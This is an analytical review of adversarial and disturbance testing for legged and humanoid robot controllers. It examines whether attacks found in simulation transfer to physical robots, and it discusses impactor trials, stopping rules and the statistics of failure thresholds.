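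The two measures in the table also favour the attacker. It is usually rewarded for rocking the body, whereas the volunteers only had to make the robot fall. With the coefficient of 0.05 that Shi's group used to produce falls elsewhere, a roll rate of 5.04 radians per second earns about 1.3 points per step, more than the one-point penalty for a robot that is still up. That reward probably accounts for some of the violence of the falls. The human survival times come only from the three people who succeeded, so it is unknown how long the other 97 would have needed.

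Shi and colleagues call the contest a first attempt and acknowledge that human performance is hard to evaluate formally. The contest is good evidence that people with relevant training seldom find this weakness in a few minutes, even in the didactic policy, an easy target that had not been trained against random pushes. It is much weaker evidence about what a specialist could find in a week. Three volunteers did succeed where 1,000 trials of random pushes had failed, although they could also use the commands.

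### Failures that need two causes

Against Miki's perceptive policy, no single kind of disturbance caused a fall, but every pair did. A fall proves that a successful attack exists against the simulated robot, while a failure may only mean that the attacker searched badly. In principle, an attacker with two kinds of disturbance is at least as strong as an attacker with one, because it can set the second to zero. The surprising part of the result is therefore that single disturbances failed, and the evidence for that part is weaker.

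Whether a single kind of disturbance can topple a robot also depends on the attacker's limits. Pushes alone toppled the didactic policy when the attacker could use up to 100 newtons. Commands alone toppled Cassie in Weng's tests, where they jumped between the ends of the speed range instead of changing gradually. With larger limits, a single kind of disturbance might well defeat the perceptive policy too.

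Two small disturbances may together make a robot fall because one interferes with its recovery from the other. Suppose a sudden change of command makes the robot's body pitch forward by three degrees. If the measured orientation is off by three degrees in the opposite direction, the lean is hidden from the controller, which corrects it late. A small force on a swinging foot could also disrupt the recovery by making the foot land in the wrong place. This fits the result, but the comparison records only whether the robot fell, so it cannot confirm the explanation.

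Testing one disturbance at a time can therefore give false reassurance. The perceptive policy would have passed all three separate checks. Three kinds of disturbance make only three pairs, but the humanoid attack of Zhang, Cao and colleagues has ten kinds, which make 45 pairs before accounting for timing or strength. A learned attacker searches the combinations together.

Combined causes may also be more common in the field than they seem. Two unrelated faults that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in a given minute would both occur in about one minute in a million. But faults on a walking robot are often related. A slipping foot disturbs the robot's balance and causes errors in the state estimate, and an operator who sees the stumble may reverse the command. One patch of wet floor could therefore produce all three disturbances in Shi's attack space.

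### Policies that look alike under random disturbances

In the published version of their humanoid study, *Keep on Going* (2026), Zhang's group trained one set of policies without disturbances, another with domain randomisation and a third against the attacker that chooses when to act. They then tested each set in simulation against random disturbances and learned attacks. Both altered the same quantities within the same limits.

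Most of the limits were small. The attacker could change each component of the gravity vector by 0.05, or about three degrees of tilt, and each joint reading by less than one degree. It could shift the measured terrain heights by 2.5 centimetres, after scaling them by up to 20 per cent, and change the stiffness, damping and torque of each joint by 5 per cent. The robots survived as follows, with figures that cover walking over terrain and imitating whole-body movements together:

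| Training | Success under random disturbances (%) | Success under learned attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3 ± 7.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Domain randomisation | 94.4 ± 5.7 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Learned attacks | 97.4 ± 2.1 | 95.7 ± 6.4 |

The random test alone gives little reason to prefer the third set of policies to the second. They differ by three percentage points on that test, which is less than the spread in the results, but by more than 95 points under attack. Domain randomisation clearly helped against the disturbances it resembled, but it gave no measurable protection when a learned attack chose disturbances from the same range.

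Part of this contrast comes from the experiment's design, because each set of policies does well on the kind of disturbance it trained on. But the policies trained against attacks also did well under random disturbances, while training with random disturbances did not improve survival under attack.

The 95.7 per cent figure applies only to the attacks in that test, and a new attacker might find other weaknesses. After Shi's group repaired the didactic policy, a second attacker toppled it again with sideways pushes, which the first attacker could not use.

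Shi and colleagues found that randomisation had a similar limit on the ANYmal robot. They trained a policy with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second, then trained an attacker with the same maximum force. The attacker still made the robot fall, although the policy withstood stronger attacks than one trained without those pushes. The size of the improvement varied with the terrain.

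Random tests can distinguish robust policies from fragile ones when the disturbances are strong enough. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) added random changes to the velocity command while a two-legged robot tried to walk at 0.5 metres per second. At the highest noise level, the policy with adversarial training succeeded 73 per cent of the time, and the policy without it 12 per cent. Increasing the noise is an easy way to expose a fragile policy, but a tester may have to raise it beyond anything the robot will meet, and a fall under such strong noise says little about weaknesses to small disturbances.

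### A controller without a neural network

Shi and colleagues also successfully attacked a simulated Unitree A1 under model predictive control, which suggests that these failures are not specific to neural networks, known for reacting sharply to small changes in their inputs. The controller was an adapted version of an open-source one written for another four-legged robot, the Mini Cheetah. The attacker could use only commands and orientation errors, with the same limits and reward settings as against the perceptive policy.

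The controller plans from an estimate of the robot's state, though it uses no trained network. If the estimated tilt is off by three degrees, the controller can calculate the best forces for a posture the robot is not in. Any controller that relies on the same estimator is vulnerable to this error, whether it is hand-designed or learned.

The evidence is a single demonstration on one adapted controller. It includes no fall rate or smallest effective disturbance, so it cannot show whether model predictive control is more or less fragile than a learned policy. Shi's group warn that fair comparisons are difficult because robots and sensors differ and it is hard to prove that each controller is the best of its kind.

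Weng's tests add some support from two-legged robots. Two of the controllers they tested used conventional feedback based on a mathematical model of the gait. One tolerated sudden acceleration but not sudden braking, and the other tolerated braking but not acceleration. Weng and colleagues also mention a related fault in the manufacturer's own controller for Digit, a commercial humanoid. Moving the speed joystick quickly back and forth could make the physical robot fall, until a software update apparently fixed the fault.

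### Worst cases and failure rates

A robot that falls in every attacked trial may still be unlikely to fall in use if the harmful sequences of disturbances are rare. Miki's policy completed its mountain loop without a fall, although an attacker can topple it in simulation with small disturbances.

*Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (November 2026), a study of software for surgical robots, illustrates the same problem. It compared random search with guided search, using four runs of 4,603 simulations for each controller and method. Random search spread its tests across the possible conditions, while guided search concentrated them where failures were common. The share of guided tests that fail therefore depends on both the controller and how well the search works. Engineers can use that share to compare two versions of a controller under the same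 search, but not to estimate how often either version would fail in an operating room.

The conclusion is even weaker when an attacker finds nothing. The attacker that Shi's group trained on the negated walking reward never caused a fall, while an attacker with a better reward did. An engineer who had tried only the first would have finished the search without discovering that the robot was vulnerable. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* points out that only a few studies have tried to generate failures for legged robots, so there is little experience of which searches to trust.

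Random sampling has the advantage of supporting claims about probability. Weng and colleagues required 342 consecutive safe runs before they accepted a set of conditions as almost safe. A robot that failed in 2 per cent of such runs would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. But the guarantee covers only disturbances drawn in the same way as those in the test. The didactic policy passed 1,000 trials of random pushes, but every learned attack still defeated it.

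## Does an attack found in simulation also defeat the physical robot?

In their 2024 study, Shi and colleagues also attacked a physical ANYmal while it ran Miki's perceptive policy on flat ground. The robot lost its balance, as the simulated robot had under the same kind of attack.

In this test, the attacker could add errors to the robot's estimated orientation and choose its velocity command. It could not push on the feet, because outside forces are hard to reproduce accurately on a real robot. The two remaining disturbances only change the policy's inputs in software, so the team could apply them in the same way in simulation and on hardware. A different outcome would then point to a difference between the simulated and physical robots rather than to a badly copied attack.

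The limits were the same as in the earlier simulations, which allowed up to 3 degrees of error in each orientation angle. Shi's group then scaled the orientation errors down to find the smallest that still caused a failure, and reported results at two limits.

| Limit on orientation error | Simulated robot | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | Stayed up | Stayed up |
| 3° | Fell | Began to fall, then early stop |

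### Two degrees and three degrees

Both in simulation and on the physical robot, the failure threshold for this attacker and this policy lies above 2 degrees and no higher than 3. The match is coarse, because the table would look the same if the simulated robot's threshold were 2.1 degrees and the physical robot's were 2.9, which would mean the physical robot tolerated errors 38 per cent larger. A few trials at limits between 2 and 3 degrees would have narrowed the range.

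The trial at 2 degrees also serves as a control. Shi and colleagues describe rescaling the orientation errors but mention no change to the commands, so the physical robot probably received the hostile commands at full strength. It stayed upright, which suggests that those commands could not topple it even with a smaller orientation error added. This agrees with the simulations, where neither commands alone nor orientation errors alone toppled the robot.

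But scaling down an attack is different from training one for the lower limit. An attacker trained with errors of up to 3 degrees learns a strategy suited to that limit, which may work poorly when the errors are shrunk by a third. An attacker trained within 2 degrees might find another sequence that works. The measured threshold therefore applies to this attacker, and smaller errors could also defeat the policy.

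The limits also apply to roll, pitch and yaw separately, while the policy receives orientation as a gravity vector. For roll φ and pitch θ, that vector is

$$g = (\sin\theta,\ -\cos\theta\,\sin\phi,\ -\cos\theta\,\cos\phi)$$

For a level robot, the formula gives (0, 0, −1). It does not include yaw, the robot's heading, so an error in yaw does not affect this input to the policy. Errors in roll and pitch can combine. If the robot is level and both angles are wrong by 3 degrees, the "down" direction the policy receives is off by 4.2 degrees. If both are wrong by 2 degrees, it is off by 2.8 degrees.

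The physical robot's state estimator also makes errors. The team seems most likely to have added the attacker's error to the estimator's output, in which case the two errors combined. An added error of 2 degrees makes a total of 3 degrees if the estimator is off by 1 degree in the same direction, but only 1 degree if it is off by 1 degree in the opposite direction. A simulated policy gets its orientation from the simulator, with whatever noise the engineers add. The simulated and physical robots could therefore fail at different total errors even though the added errors match.

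### The early stop and the joint trajectories

The physical trial was stopped early, before the robot hit the ground, to protect the hardware. Shi and colleagues do not say what triggered the stop, which could have been a tilt angle or an operator's judgement.

The stopping rule matters because a robot that tips badly sometimes catches itself. In simulation, the tester can let the robot continue and see whether it recovers. On the hardware, stopping too early would turn a stumble into a recorded failure. The group describes its pictures of the physical robot as showing a fall, so the stop probably came late, but a physical "failure" here still means that a person or program predicted a fall. Early stopping cannot explain why the robot stayed up at 2 degrees.

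Testers can easily check such a rule in simulation by letting each run continue past the point where the rule would have stopped it and counting how often the robot recovers. If it almost never does, an early stop on the hardware is nearly as good evidence of a successful attack as a fall, provided that the simulator models recoveries accurately.

Shi and colleagues also plot the joint angles over time for the falls in simulation and on the physical robot. These plots are useful because the same attack can make the two robots fall for different reasons. One might trip over its own leg while the other leans too far to recover. If the joints move alike until the robot loses its balance, the two falls probably had the same cause.

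The group calls the simulated and physical behaviour consistent, but gives no numerical measure of the similarity. Some resemblance would appear anyway, because the same policy and PD law drive the joints in both settings. A stricter comparison would focus on the last second or so before the fall. It would also use the difference between two runs on the same physical robot as a baseline, since these never match exactly. If a simulated run differs from a physical run by no more than that, the match is about as good as anyone could ask for.

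### Live or replayed, and how many times?

Shi and colleagues do not say whether the attacker was running during the physical trial. It could have run live, since all its inputs are available on the real robot, or the team could have replayed a sequence that had succeeded in simulation. The paper plots the commands and orientation errors that toppled the physical robot, but these are consistent with either possibility.

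A live attacker can use the robot's joint readings to correct for differences between the simulator and the robot. If a foot lands 0.04 seconds later than it would in simulation, the attacker can delay its next disturbance by two control steps. Success would then mean that the attacker's way of choosing disturbances works on the real robot, even if the simulator's timing is slightly wrong. A replayed sequence can't adjust, so it works only if the physical robot's movements and their timing nearly match the simulation until the robot loses its balance. Its success would therefore be stronger evidence that the simulator is accurate.

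The interpretation of the result at 2 degrees also depends on the missing detail of whether the attacker ran live or replayed a sequence. A live attacker would have failed despite adjusting to the physical robot. A replayed sequence might have failed only because it fell out of step with the robot's stride, and a live attacker could still have succeeded.

Shi and colleagues also don't report the number of physical trials, either in the paper or in the text of the project page. If they ran one trial at each limit, and the robot had an even chance of falling in each, the reported pattern of no failure at 2 degrees and a failure at 3 would appear by luck one time in four. Many trials with the same outcome would be much stronger evidence for the threshold.

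Showing that an attack caused the fall takes fewer repeated trials than establishing the threshold. Given its record in the mountains, Miki's policy should hardly ever fall on flat ground without an attack, so a fall during an attack that also works in simulation is unlikely to be a coincidence.

*ANNIE* (2025) studied attacks on robots that carry out instructions. It altered recorded sequences of camera images and actions for an apple-cutting task and replayed them on a physical robot holding a knife. In 4 of 10 trials, the robot pointed the knife towards a nearby person and approached them. At that success rate, a team that ran only one trial would probably have concluded that the attack doesn't transfer.

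### Is the attack realistic?

Shi and colleagues argue that the state estimator makes errors about as large as those in the attack even when nobody attacks it. They recorded a peak error of almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor, using motion capture, in which external cameras track a robot's true movement. They add that such errors tend to grow on uneven or slippery ground and when something disturbs the robot, and conclude that "the risk of encountering such failures during operation is non-negligible".

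The argument is reasonable as far as size goes, because a 3-degree limit lets the attacker add about as much error to one angle as the robot's own software sometimes produces. But the group quotes the peak error without stating which angle it occurred in, which would help in judging the comparison. Yaw is usually the hardest angle to keep correct, because an inertial sensor can't determine it from gravity, and a yaw error doesn't change the gravity vector. The attacker can also use its full limit in roll and pitch together, while the quoted peak need not have occurred in both at once.

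However, the attacker's errors can have the same peak as natural errors but different timing. A natural error might reach 3 degrees while the robot is stable, then fade without consequences. The attacker trains to time its errors to do the most harm. The smoothness penalty makes those errors look more natural, but they can still come at the worst moment.

The size of a false sensor reading can be a poor guide to the harm it does. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, false sensor readings made a humanoid fall even though a defending program rejected large tilt readings.

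Natural errors depend on what the robot is doing, which strengthens the case made by Shi's group. The estimator's errors grow when a foot slips, which is also when the robot most needs a correct estimate. Badly timed errors are therefore more common than they would be by chance, but the group did not measure how much more common.

In a single search, orientation errors of up to 3 degrees did not topple the simulated robot by themselves, which suggests that natural errors of that size would not either. The robot also has to receive the wrong command at the wrong time. Within its limits, the attacker can repeatedly swing the forward command from +0.5 to −0.5 metres per second in 0.4 seconds, in time with the orientation errors. A person might reverse a joystick that quickly once, to avoid a collision, but is much less likely to do it several times in rhythm with an error they cannot see.

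A navigation program is a more plausible source of bad commands, because it may use the same state estimate as the policy. Even an error in the estimated yaw could then do harm, because the program may keep correcting the robot's course, which would make its commands vary with the estimator's errors.

An intruder could also take control of a robot. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a security flaw in commercial robots that allows this. But an intruder who controls a robot has little need for small, well-timed disturbances, because they could make it fall directly, for example by steering it down stairs.

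The best test of realism would be to record orientation errors and real commands together over many hours of walking, feed the recordings into the simulator and count the falls. Combining errors from one walk with commands from another would lose any natural link between them. The published motion-capture comparison covers only the errors. It supports the view that each part of the attack is possible, but it does not show how often the whole combination occurs, so calling that likelihood "non-negligible" is still a judgement.

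### What one robot and one attack can support

Shi and colleagues also conclude more broadly that vulnerabilities found in simulation reflect the controller's weaknesses in the real world. How well their experiment supports this depends on how broadly the claim is read.

If the claim is that this particular failure transfers, the evidence is good. Disturbances that topple the simulated ANYmal also destabilise the real one, and one example is enough to show that transfer can happen. The main doubt is whether the real robot would have recovered if it had not been stopped early.

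The evidence that the threshold transfers is weaker. The group tested one rescaled attacker at two limits, 2 and 3 degrees, in an unknown number of trials. If the outcomes were repeatable, they rule out a large mismatch, because the robot would have stayed up at 3 degrees if the physical threshold were twice the simulated one, and should have fallen at 2 degrees if it were half. The experiment doesn't test a threshold for the commands, since the group reports rescaling only the orientation errors.

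One case is almost no evidence that simulated weaknesses transfer in general. The team needed an attack it could run safely, with disturbances that software could copy exactly. A weakness that depends on how a foot slides over wet rock might transfer much less well, because simulators model contact with the ground only roughly. A different policy on the same robot might also rely on details of the simulator that Miki's policy does not rely on.

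To measure how well simulation results transfer to hardware in general, a team has to try many disturbances on the physical robot, including some that simulation predicts are harmless. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) did this with 120 disturbances on the LeoRover, a wheeled robot that navigates with a neural network.

| Result in simulation | Physical robot failed | Physical robot was safe |
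|---|---|---|
| Failure | 58 | 3 |
| No failure | 28 | 31 |

Of the 61 disturbances that caused a failure in simulation, 58 (95 per cent) also caused one on the physical robot. But 28 of the 59 disturbances that were harmless in simulation also made the robot fail, so the simulator missed about a third of the physical failures in the sample. Testing only the 61 disturbances that caused simulated failures would not have revealed these misses. These proportions depend on the mix of disturbances, which the researchers selected from different groups for the physical tests, and they cannot be generalised to walking robots.

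In a table like this, the ANYmal experiment would supply one failure in both simulation and hardware, at 3 degrees, and one safe result in both, at 2 degrees. The simulated and physical results agree in both cases, but these are two versions of the same attack, and even a mediocre simulator would often predict both results correctly. If it were right 70 per cent of the time and the cases were independent, it would get both right about half the time.

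### Attacks on physical robots since 2024

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no second attack on a walking policy running on a physical four-legged or humanoid robot. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, published in February 2026, still relies on the 2024 ANYmal study.

Newer attacks on walking policies have mostly been tested only in simulation. AGMR, the gradient method of Zhang and colleagues, attacks ANYmal in the RaiSim simulator. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same simulator and adds Aliengo, another four-legged robot. The humanoid study of Zhang and colleagues includes trials on a physical Unitree G1, but those trials compare trained policies with no attacker running.

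*StepTrigger* (2026) attacks the program that chooses a legged robot's waypoints, not the walking controller. Its experiments also run in a simulator, Gazebo, and it lists tests on physical legged robots as future work. It names noisy foot contacts, motor delays and calibration errors among the likely complications on real hardware.

The closest physical result concerns a humanoid's arms. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, attacked safety filters, which are programs that check a robot's movement commands and change them when the robot gets too close to an obstacle. One such filter, the Safe Set Algorithm, picks the command closest to the requested one that satisfies

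$$\dot{\phi} \le -\eta \quad \text{whenever } \phi > 0$$

Here φ is a safety index that becomes positive when the robot is too close to the obstacle, φ̇ is its rate of change, and η sets how fast the index must fall.

The attacker needs no access to the robot's software while the robot is working, but must know the filter and its settings beforehand. The attacker submits one extra task through the normal user interface. The arm can move safely from its starting point to either the original target or the extra one. But on the way from the extra target to the original one, it approaches the obstacle too fast for the filter to turn it away in time. Raising η prevents this collision only up to a point. Beyond that, the arm cannot carry out any command that satisfies the condition, and the attack works again.

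Bao and colleagues found attacks against seven filters in simulation. For each filter, they randomly chose one of the attacks that used only the upper body and a fixed obstacle, then recreated the scene around a physical Unitree G1. All seven attacks produced the same kind of failure as in simulation. If fewer than 65 per cent of such attacks transferred, the chance of seven successes in a row would be less than 5 per cent.

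That is a broader sample than the ANYmal experiment offers, and choosing at random guards against picking only the attacks most likely to work. But the group chose only from scenes it could copy faithfully, partly because the simulation benchmark had been properly tested on hardware only for the upper body. In simulation, the original movements reportedly cleared the obstacle by as little as 0.02 centimetres, a margin too small to reproduce reliably by placing an obstacle in front of a real robot. Either the unit is a misprint or the physical scenes left more room.

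The seven trials produced the same kind of failure as simulation, but they provide no thresholds to compare. None of the trials involved walking, so they didn't test the filters on a slipping foot or a robot losing its balance.

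## Which attacks are too dangerous or too hard to reproduce on a physical robot?

In simulation, Shi and colleagues' attacker could disturb the orientation estimate, the velocity command and the feet of a robot running Miki's perceptive policy. On the physical ANYmal, they did not disturb the feet because they could control external forces only in simulation. Other physical tests of legged robots have the same limit. Software can reproduce a false sensor reading or an adversarial command exactly on hardware, but to apply a push, something must touch the robot.

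### Adding an error and applying a force

The policy on a physical robot receives the robot's orientation and command as numbers, so a few lines of code between the state estimator and the policy can add an error to the roll angle for a single control step, just as in simulation. If the robot leans too far, the software can restore the true values at the next control step, 0.02 seconds later, whereas a tester cannot stop a heavy object that is already flying towards the robot.

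A simulator can easily apply a force to a robot's foot by adding it to the other forces acting on the foot at each step. On real hardware, a device would have to hold the foot. A foot swinging at 1 metre per second moves 2 centimetres in one control step, and the device would have to follow it while changing its force by no more than 1.5 newtons at a time. The device's weight would also disturb the leg. A 500-gram attachment weighs almost 5 newtons, a third of the attacker's force limit.

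A push on the body is easier to deliver but still hard to copy. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* that simulated pushes often keep the same direction while the robot's body turns, and follow ideal patterns such as a short spike. To copy one, a tester would have to control the timing and duration of contact, which they consider impossible with a robot that reacts. Some simulated pushes, such as those used by Rudin and colleagues, change the body's speed instantly instead of applying a force, which no real object can do.

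Other attacks are easy to inject but could break the robot. In simulation, Shi and colleagues used commands and orientation errors to cause body collisions and overloaded knees. Software could send the same inputs to a real ANYmal, but a successful attack might damage a leg or motor.

Simulated pushes can also be far too strong for hardware. In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for Tiangong 3.0, a 64.5-kilogram humanoid, to get up after falls and carry on walking. In simulated tests, they pushed its torso with 1,600 to 2,000 newtons for 0.3 seconds, enough to accelerate a free body of the same mass to between 7.4 and 9.3 metres per second. On the physical robot, they used kicks instead.

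### What the safeguards change

Testers protect a robot by stopping trials early, hanging it from a support, adding padding, or limiting how often it falls. Each of these safeguards can change the data.

When testers stop a run early, as in the ANYmal attack, they are predicting that the robot would have fallen. Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Hold Before You Step*, found that the stopping rule can affect results even in simulation. They pushed a simulated Unitree G1 and at first ended any run in which it tilted by more than 0.35 radians (20 degrees), but this ended some runs while the robot was still standing and lifting its arms. They raised the limit to 1.0 radian (57 degrees) and rescored all 4,372 runs. Forty runs changed to recoveries and 22 to failures. These were only 1.4 per cent of the runs, but they changed two of the study's decisions. The counts were stable for limits between 34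 and 69 degrees, but a tester who lets a real robot lean that far has little time left to catch it.

In *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, Azulay, Xu and colleagues (2026) pushed a physical G1 with its policy switched off, then turned the policy on when the robot had tilted 20 degrees. This guaranteed a real fall for the policy to soften and recover from, but the trials could not show whether the policy would have prevented the fall.

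Protective software can also end a test early. *SafeFall* (2025) combines a program that predicts unavoidable falls with a policy that limits damage during the fall. Its physical trials on a G1 included falls caused by a rope while the robot ran at 3 metres per second. Once such software takes over from the walking policy, the tester never learns whether that policy would have recovered.

An overhead rope prevents a hard landing, but if it is tight, it also carries part of the robot's weight and resists tipping. A slack rope lets the robot move freely until the rope tightens and ends the trial. The tester must then judge whether the robot would have fallen.

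Padding spreads an impact over a longer time and lowers its peak force. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped a 5-kilogram weight from 1 metre onto a soft material that stiffens when something hits it. A 6-millimetre layer cut the peak force from 86.8 to 25.8 kilonewtons, and a 12-millimetre layer cut it to 11.2 kilonewtons. The weight landed at about 4.4 metres per second each time, but the peak force varied by a factor of almost eight.

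Padding also allows more trials. In the same study, unprotected robot joints failed after about 20 drops from 1 metre, while padded ones still worked after more than 40. Light padding probably has little effect on how a robot walks before it falls, unless the push lands on the pad.

A soft floor can affect the result of a test. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a physical G1 could stand up from a mat, with ten trials for each method. An existing policy called HoST succeeded in 99 per cent of the paper's simulated trials on flat ground, but in only one of the ten on the mat. The mat may have caused part of the drop, or the policy may have transferred badly to the robot. The comparison had no hard floor, so it cannot separate the two explanations. The paper's own policy succeeded in all ten trials, so the mat did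 not make standing up impossible.

### Thirty-six impacts on a humanoid

Weng and colleagues, who had earlier tested Cassie in simulation, wanted to replace hand pushes, kicks and thrown yoga balls with a repeatable blow. In a study published at the 2024 International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), they used a pneumatic linear impactor, which drives a 6.4-kilogram head along a straight line with compressed air. Researchers had already used the same device to study injuries and hockey helmets. Between 1.5 and 4.4 metres per second, the air pressure determined the head's peak speed to within 0.1 metres per second.

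The head struck Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit from the front while the robot stepped in place. The centre of the striking face was 99.2 centimetres above the ground. The group compared three controllers.

| Controller | How it works | Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| TM | Plans steps by a set of rules and calculates the joint torques from a physical model | 13 |
| TL | A learned policy sets targets for the body and feet, and a model-based controller follows them | 9 |
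| AR | An earlier version of the manufacturer's controller, whose design is not public | 14 |

The operator started at about 50 pounds per square inch and gradually raised the pressure to at most 95. To protect Digit, the group stopped testing a controller after two falls in a row. They also fixed a 5.4-centimetre foam block to the robot at the expected point of impact and put more foam on the striking face. They tied the robot loosely to an overhead rail, so it never fell to the ground. The group used the operator's observations and the recorded motion to decide which trials counted as falls.

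The robot was harder to control than the machine. AR stood still when its commanded speed was zero, so the operator had to keep it stepping with small speed commands. The head reached its peak speed before it touched the robot, by an average of 0.018 seconds for AR and 0.072 seconds for TM. Over all 36 impacts, this gap varied by about 0.034 seconds either side of its average. An attacker that acts 50 times a second makes one or two decisions in 0.034 seconds, so even this machine could not reproduce the timing of a learned attack. The group did not try to hit the robot at a chosen point in its stride, which it considered unfair.

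The group calls TM the statistically best controller but does not explain the ranking. TM withstood a momentum of 26.376 kilogram-metres per second (kg·m/s), close to the 26.506 kg·m/s reported for straight punches by Olympic boxers. With a 6.4-kilogram head, that corresponds to a speed of 4.12 metres per second. But AR recovered from a hit at 4.23 metres per second, or 27.1 kg·m/s, so TM's ranking must rest on something other than the hardest single hit.

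### Momentum and force

Weng's group describes each impact by the head's momentum, its mass multiplied by its speed, and argues that force would be an unfair measure. The force F on the robot and the motion of the head are linked by

$$\int F\,dt = m\,(v_{\text{before}}-v_{\text{after}})$$

where m is the mass of the head and v is its speed, with a negative sign if it bounces back. The tester can set the mass and the speed before contact. The force also depends on how long contact lasts, which the robot's own response affects. If the head arrives at 4 metres per second and stops in 0.02 seconds, the average force is 1,280 newtons. If the robot gives way and the head takes 0.04 seconds to stop, the average is 640 newtons. In the Digit trials, the head slowed down faster against AR than against TM, especially at high speeds. Ranking the impacts by force would have assigned different strengths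 to equal blows.

The striking head's momentum doesn't fully describe a blow either. A head that arrives at 4 metres per second and bounces back at 0.5 metres per second delivers 12.5 per cent more momentum than it carried. The height of the impact also affects how much the blow tips the robot.

Duration matters too, even when the total momentum is the same. Kim and colleagues model a standing robot as an inverted pendulum that can shift the pressure under its feet but cannot step. If the robot responds at once, the largest constant force it can withstand for a time T is

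$$F_{\max}=\frac{M\omega^2 b}{1-e^{-\omega T}}$$

Here M is the robot's mass, b is the distance from the centre of its stance to the edge of its support, and ω describes how quickly it topples (3.79 per second for the G1). Multiplying the force by T gives the impulse, the total momentum delivered. The largest impulse the robot can withstand is 43 per cent higher for a 0.2-second push than for an instantaneous blow, because the robot can resist during the push. In this model, a push of 20 newton-seconds spread over 0.2 seconds is about as hard to withstand as a sudden blow of 14 newton-seconds.

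The conversion from a simulated push to a physical one is simple arithmetic. One of the push tests that Shi and colleagues ran in simulation applied up to 100 newtons for 0.2 seconds:

$$100\ \text{N}\times 0.2\ \text{s}=20\ \text{N·s}=20\ \text{kg·m/s}$$

This is about three quarters of the 26.4 kg·m/s that TM withstood. *Bracing for Impact* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simulated humanoid that can brace itself against walls recovered from a push of the same size and duration. *RecoverFormer* (2026) simulates pushes of 50 to 300 newtons for 0.1 seconds.

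| Source | Robot | Push or impact | Impulse or momentum (kg·m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Simulated ANYmal | Up to 100 N for 0.2 s | Up to 20 |
| Yang and colleagues | Simulated humanoid | 100 N for 0.2 s | 20 |
| *RecoverFormer* | Simulated G1 | 50–300 N for 0.1 s | 5–30 |
| Fu and colleagues | Simulated Tiangong 3.0 | 1,600–2,000 N for 0.3 s | 480–600 |
| Weng and colleagues | Physical Digit | 6.4 kg at 4.12 m/s | 26.4 |

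An impulse of 20 newton-seconds would change the speed of the 50-kilogram ANYmal by about 0.4 metres per second. Although the pushes can be expressed in the same units, they can't be used to rank the robots because the tests differed. ANYmal walked forward on four legs, and any sideways push came from the same side. Digit stepped in place on two legs and took a padded blow from the front, almost a metre above the ground.

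Total impulse is also a poor measure of a learned attack. An attacker limited to 100 newtons can push forwards for 0.2 seconds and then backwards for 0.2 seconds. The total impulse is zero, but the robot may still fall because the backward push arrives while the robot is recovering from the forward one. The impactor delivers one hit at a time, so it can test how large a blow a robot withstands but cannot reproduce this sequence.

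### When a harder hit does less

Under TL, Digit recovered from a hit at 3.214 m/s but fell after one at 3.216 m/s. The momentum differed by only 0.0128 kg·m/s, less than 0.1%, so something other than speed must have determined the outcome.

AR fell when hit at 3.89 metres per second but recovered at 4.23. The impactor's speed was repeatable to within 0.1 metres per second, so variation in its speed can't explain why AR fell at the lower speed. Weng and colleagues also mention a hit on AR at 4.26 metres per second and count two falls in the three hits, which implies that AR fell at 4.26 too.

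The timing of the push within the stride is a likely cause of the reversals. Tests in *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) changed a walking robot's speed by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 metres per second at different moments of a step. The robot reliably withstood the smallest change. Larger changes made it fail mainly when its body was already moving quickly in the direction of the push. In Bora's simulation, a weak push at one point in the stride toppled more robots than a push four times as strong. Weng's group recorded which foot was on the ground at each impact and whether the other was rising or coming down, but did not establish what caused the reversals.

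Some reversals are likely among 36 impacts even if every increase in speed makes a fall more probable, so they do not show that harder hits are safer. Suppose AR falls 40 per cent of the time at 3.89 metres per second and 60 per cent of the time at 4.23. One hit at each speed would then produce a fall at the lower speed and a recovery at the higher one in 16 per cent of cases (0.4 × 0.4).

But the results do rule out a fixed speed below which each controller always stands and above which it always falls. When the timing of a disturbance varies, a single failure threshold can mislead, so a tester needs the probability of a fall at each strength.

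### Fewer trials for weaker controllers

Stopping after two consecutive falls protects the robot but leaves the least data on the controllers that fall most. TL received only nine hits, against 13 for TM and 14 for AR. If a controller falls with the same probability p at every hit, the average number of hits before two falls in a row is

$$N=\frac{1+p}{p^2}$$

A controller that falls a quarter of the time would receive 20 hits on average, one that falls half the time would receive six, and one that falls three quarters of the time would receive about three. The Digit trials did not follow this formula exactly because the pressure rose as they went on, but controllers that fall more often would still tend to receive fewer hits.

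The rule also distorts the recorded failure rate. If a controller has a 50 per cent chance of falling at each hit, one series in four ends after two hits with a recorded failure rate of 100 per cent, which on its own makes the controller look far worse than it is.

Raising the pressure step by step also means that a series that ends early contains no hits at higher speeds, even though the controller might have recovered from some of them. AR recovered from a harder hit than one that had made it fall. The hardest hits also tend to come last, when the robot is most worn, so the effects of wear can be mistaken for those of speed. A tester could instead lower the pressure after each fall and raise it after each recovery. The hits would then cluster around the speed at which the controller falls about half the time, and a weak controller could receive as many hits as a strong one, but the robot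 would fall more often.

### A pendulum test for a future standard

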